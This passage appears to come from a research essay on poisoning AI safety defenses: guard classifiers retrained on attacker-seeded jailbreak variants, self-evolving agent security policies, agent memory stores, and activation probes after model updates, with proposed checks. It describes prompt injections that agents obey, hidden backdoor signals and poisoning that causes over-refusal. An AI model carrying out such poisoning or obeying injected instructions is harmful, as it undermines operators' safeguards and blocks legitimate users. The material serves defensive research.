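The other defense is to have a model that resists injections write the variants. When Meta SecAlign wrote them, the guard flagged 0% of harmless law questions, down from 98%. The researchers tested this only against that one attack and caution that their attacks were fixed and written by hand. An attacker who adapted could probably do much better, as Nasr and colleagues did with adaptive attacks against Meta SecAlign.

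Those adaptive attackers could see how the model responded, though. Someone trying to poison a guard can't watch the variants being written and may have to wait for the next release to learn whether the attempt worked. That should make the search for a working attack much slower, unless the attacker can build a good copy of the operator's system.

An attacker can also leave out the injection and just write jailbreaks that mention the target. This attack is harder to screen for but much weaker. In the tests with product names, it made the guard flag only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions that named the product. Securing the model that writes the variants therefore looks like the most valuable precaution.

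### Rules that are too broad

Defenses that store rules can learn bad rules even when every part appears to work. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, attacked SED through its normal learning process. They planted an instruction in content that an office agent would read, telling the agent to add an outsider to a private chat channel. The agent obeyed, SED's judge correctly marked the action as harmful, and SED wrote a rule to prevent it. But the rule was often too broad and made the agent treat adding anyone to a channel as suspicious.

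Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one poisoned task, it completed 18 of 50 (36%), and in a second batch of runs it completed 52%. It still completed all its unrelated tasks. The original injection failed in all 60 later trials, so the defense would have looked perfect to someone who measured only the attack success rate.

This attack works only if the agent follows the injected instructions. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b followed them, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did not, so SED had no harmful task to learn from with those three. Hardening the main model against injection can therefore also protect the system that learns from its failures.

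More direct attacks on SED failed. For example, fake records of harmful actions did not fool the judge in any of ten cases. SED's weak point was how it generalized from a real attack. It could also poison itself without an attacker, because the judge sometimes marked legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague, as harmful. Le and colleagues had seen the same kind of error slightly reduce performance on harmless tasks.

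*Membrane* (2026) describes a similar defense, which stores each harmful pattern next to a harmless request that resembles it. The researchers poisoned its memory at rates of up to 20%. Poisoning meant to let harmful requests through raised the share that got through only from 2.1% to 2.5%. Poisoning meant to block harmless requests raised the share refused from 10.8% to 15.4%, or to 32.1% when the attacker could write directly into the memory.

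Poisoning these two memory-based defenses mostly made them refuse too much, while poisoning a retrained guard could also make it miss attacks. One likely reason is that Membrane's guard uses retrieved memories only as background for its verdict, whereas retraining changes the guard itself.

### Poisoned notes in ordinary agents

Many agents keep notes to improve at their everyday work, and attackers who poison these notes can do more than cause refusals. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that read one poisoned piece of content and then carried on with ordinary tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems it used. After the researchers tuned the poison to each memory system, the range was 30% to 71%.

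A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack but didn't reliably stop it. With about 50 earlier conversations in memory, one system never acted on the poison in a later session, but another did in 45% of runs.

Agents that save more are easier to poison. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents with the same underlying model. OpenClaw, which saves more selectively, stored the attacker's instruction in 34% of cases, while HERMES stored it in 67%. HERMES also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for it. Once stored, the instruction affected a later session 65% of the time on HERMES and 17% on OpenClaw.

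Malicious training input may be hardest to recognize when it is completely true. *OEP* (2026) describes an attack that feeds an agent correct solutions to unusual problems so that it adopts them as general rules. One agent's accuracy on school math problems fell from 91% to 40%. A language model that checked inputs and memories for false or harmful content cut the success rates of four other attacks to below 15%, but it cut this attack's rate only from 59% to 40%. The attack worked well only when these unusual problems made up most of what the agent was reflecting on, so mixing in ordinary examples should help.

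### Can a defense be fast, general and hard to poison?

Huang and colleagues claim in their closing impact statement that rapid response can't combine fast adaptation, strong generalization and resistance to manipulated training data, but they don't prove it. Their experiments show that one fast system that generalizes well is easy to poison. Someone might still be able to build one that also resists poisoning.

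There are good reasons to expect some conflict between updating quickly and updating reliably. The step that turns one jailbreak into many useful examples will also turn a bad example into many bad ones. A rule broad enough to stop new versions of an attack is also more likely to stop harmless requests. Most ways of checking an update take time.

But the strict version of the claim is probably wrong. Changing the model that writes the variants stopped the tested attack without adding an obvious delay. Learning theory doesn't suggest it is impossible either, since a few false labels do limited damage in the simplest setting.

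*Membrane* tested a defense that kept learning from an attack it had never seen. The defense improved on 11 of 12 test streams and held up fairly well against poisoning. However, it also refused more harmless requests on 11 of the 12 streams, and in one case the rate of these refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

The system's best protection against poisoning was to give entries from unvetted sources a tenth of the usual weight. It then never retrieved the poisoned entries, and refusals returned to about their normal level. But a genuine lesson from an unvetted source would presumably have just as little effect until someone vetted it. The three properties therefore do conflict, but the conflict seems to cause a delay that the operator can shorten rather than make it impossible to have all three.

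### Checking what goes in

Keeping bad data out of an update is easier than finding its effects afterward. The operator can limit how much any one source contributes. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a limit of one jailbreak per account would have forced the attacker to use 18 accounts, which is only a minor obstacle unless accounts require payment or identification. The limit doesn't help when a technique is so new that every example comes from the same person.

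To use such limits, the system has to record where each example came from. Dash and colleagues recommend this for agent memory, partly because screening the text isn't enough. The best of four existing injection detectors caught 68% of the researchers' attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 84% of attacks that contained suspicious wording or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Adapting the detector to memory poisoning didn't help.

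The operator can also inspect the generated variants, since poisoned text would enter the training set through them. If 60 of 3,000 variants are bad, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. At 30 seconds each, a person could read the sample in 75 minutes. In attacks meant to block harmless users, the bad variants are harmless requests labeled as jailbreaks, and a reader should recognize that the labels are wrong.

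Several such variants on the same subject would be a good reason to stop the update. A single one wouldn't prove an attack, since language models also produce harmless variants by accident. A language model could check all 3,000 variants in the same way, but a strict filter would also remove some of the unusual variants that help the guard generalize.

### Testing a rule where it is likely to fail

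When the update is a written rule, the operator can test it on harmless requests similar to the attack that prompted it. CAITLYN's verifier tests each new rule on five harmless samples, which may be unrelated to the attack. Noor and Jiang built a more targeted check for SED, in which a language model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action as the attack, such as adding a colleague to a channel. If the rule would block them, or doesn't distinguish the user's own requests from instructions in outside content, the model has to narrow it.

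Of 25 proposed rules, 15 passed the targeted check unchanged, nine passed after narrowing, and one was still too broad. The check raised the poisoned agent's success rate on legitimate requests from 52% to 88%. Showing SED one matching harmless example when it wrote the rule raised the rate to 82%. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the single example raised the rate from 44% to 72%, while the targeted check raised it to 60%. In some of the remaining failures, the agent refused even though the rule was correct.

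### Why averages mislead

An operator who tests a new guard usually checks its overall false positive rate. Suppose 0.1% of the newspaper's harmless requests mention Shakespeare and the poisoned guard blocks all of them. The overall rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1% to 1.1%. In a test on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless requests, the operator would expect 33 false positives instead of 30. Chance alone typically moves that count by five or six, so the operator would not notice the three extra.

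Even a perfect score leaves room for this problem. If the true false positive rate is p, and the test requests are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.1%. A guard that blocked every Shakespeare question and nothing else would have a rate at about that limit. The *rule of three* approximates the upper limit as 3/n after n tests with no errors.

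Spreading the tests over many topics is more useful. The newspaper could test five harmless requests on each of 1,000 topics, or 5,000 in all. If a clean guard wrongly blocks 1% of requests on every topic, it will block three or more of the five on about one topic in 100,000. A guard that blocks 98% of requests about Shakespeare will almost certainly block at least three of the five on that topic. A weaker attack is easier to miss. If the guard blocks 47% of requests on a topic, the chance that it blocks at least three of the five is 44%.

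Real guards are stricter on some topics than others, so the operator should compare the updated guard's strictness on each topic with the previous version's. The test also has to cover whatever the attacker targeted. Huang and colleagues targeted formats and product names as well as subjects, and a test that used only plain text could miss a guard that blocks multiple-choice questions.

Hidden signals are much harder to find this way, because the guard works normally when the signal is absent. The researchers trained their guards until they classified at least 90% of held-out examples correctly for each jailbreak technique, so even the poisoned guards passed a test that looked reasonable. Memory attacks can be just as hard to notice. *MemPoison* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% with no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. An operator can't test every phrase that might be a signal,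 which is another reason to focus mainly on checking the training data.

### Releasing an update in stages

A new guard can first run alongside the old one, labeling live traffic while only the old guard's decisions take effect. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the poisoned guard would flag roughly 1,000 requests about Shakespeare that the old one let through. Those extra flags hardly change the overall flag rate, but a thousand similar requests will stand out if software groups the two guards' disagreements by subject.

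The operator can then switch on the new guard for a small share of users. If 1% of users get it, about ten requests about Shakespeare will fail on the first day, so it may take several days before anyone sees a pattern. Complaints are also hard to interpret because honest updates cause them too, and a few about a poisoned topic could easily get lost among the rest. According to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, users reported a surge in false positives from that model's updated classifier, and nobody suggested that an attacker was responsible. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined another set of classifiers to respond to new threats.

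Kloft and Laskov suggest automatically pausing online learning when the false positive rate passes a threshold. They found 0.5% a reasonable threshold for their detector, which normally flagged 0.1% of harmless traffic. This pause would stop a broad attack, but the Shakespeare attack would not trigger it.

If an update turns out to be bad, the operator can go back to the previous version. That is quick for a guard classifier if the operator kept the old weights, but it also brings back the jailbreak the update was meant to stop. To remove only the poison, the operator has to find the bad examples and retrain without them. Rules and memories are easier to repair because people can read and delete them one at a time.

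Even then, deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save a new note about what it did. In Yang and colleagues' tests of the tuned attacks, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one of these new notes. A thorough rollback would restore the whole memory from before the attack, or trace every entry that came from the bad one.

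### When the model under the guard changes

A guard can also fail when the operator updates a different part of the system. For example, a probe uses the main model's activations to score each request, and flags the request if the score passes a cut-off. If the operator replaces the main model, the same request produces different activations and may get a different score.

In 18 tests with publicly available models, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probe (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*). In ten tests the false positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another test the false positive rate fell by more than 90%, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%.

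Most of the increases came from replacing a raw model with its chat version, a bigger change than most operators would make under a working guard. But among nine updates to models that were mostly already trained to follow instructions, three still changed the rate substantially, with two doubling it and one cutting it sharply.

None of this showed up in *AUROC*, a common quality measure. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it changed by less than 0.006 in every test. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts score above the fixed cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false positive rate from 1% to 15%.

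To repair this, the operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the cut-off until the probe flags 1% of them again. In the nine tests where the researchers first checked this method, the false positive rate returned to within 4% of its target on average.

But the stored prompts then need protecting. Suppose an insider replaces ten of 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that get very high scores. Those ten use up the whole 1% allowance, so the new cut-off is near the top of the score range. In the experiments, the probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

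Shire and Kim also considered an attacker who controls the model update itself. For one of three types of harm, the attacker reduced detection in three of five attempts without setting off either of two general checks. Testing each type of harm separately, with a small set of labeled harmful prompts, again caught what the averages missed. It revealed every successful attempt, although no attacker had tried to evade this test.

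A company whose guard includes a probe, as Anthropic's does, should recheck the guard whenever it retrains the main model, even when the retraining is meant to fix a jailbreak.

### How much time the checks take

Each check delays the update, which leaves users exposed to the original attack for longer. The times below are rough estimates, except the one for the outside review, which comes from a real case.

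| Check | Added delay | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each source's share | Almost none | An attacker with many accounts |
| Screen submitted jailbreaks | Seconds each | Poison without obvious instructions |
| Read 150 generated variants | About 75 minutes | Poison that the reader doesn't recognize |
| Test harmless requests by topic | Minutes to hours | Topics or formats that aren't on the list |
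| Run silently beside the old guard | About a day | Hidden signals that nobody uses that day |
| Outside review | About two weeks for Fable 5 | Whatever the reviewers don't test |

The one-day figure for a silent run follows Kloft and Laskov, who suggest collecting data for a period such as 24 hours before learning from it. A busy service could collect enough sooner. The two-week figure comes from Fable 5's return in July 2026. The Miami Herald reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new classifier before the restrictions ended, and the commerce secretary described two weeks of work with Anthropic.

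Suppose an operator takes three hours to notice an attack and ship a fix (L), and attackers then need nine hours to find another (A). By the L/(L + A) formula, a working attack exists 25% of the time. If every fix also has to wait for a 24-hour silent run, L becomes 27 hours and the share rises to 75%.

An operator can avoid much of this delay by releasing the fix early and limiting what it can do. For the first day, the new guard could send suspicious requests to a slower check or a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, instead of refusing them. If attackers have poisoned the guard against Shakespeare, readers with Shakespeare clues get slower or weaker answers for a day.

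The operator could also keep the old guard running alongside the new one and have the system act whenever either flags a request. A hidden signal in the new guard then couldn't let through anything the old guard would have stopped. The signal could still let through the new jailbreak that the update was meant to block, and the system would produce the false alarms of both guards. The poisoning studies didn't test this arrangement, but it would let the operator respond within hours and still take a day to check the update for poison.
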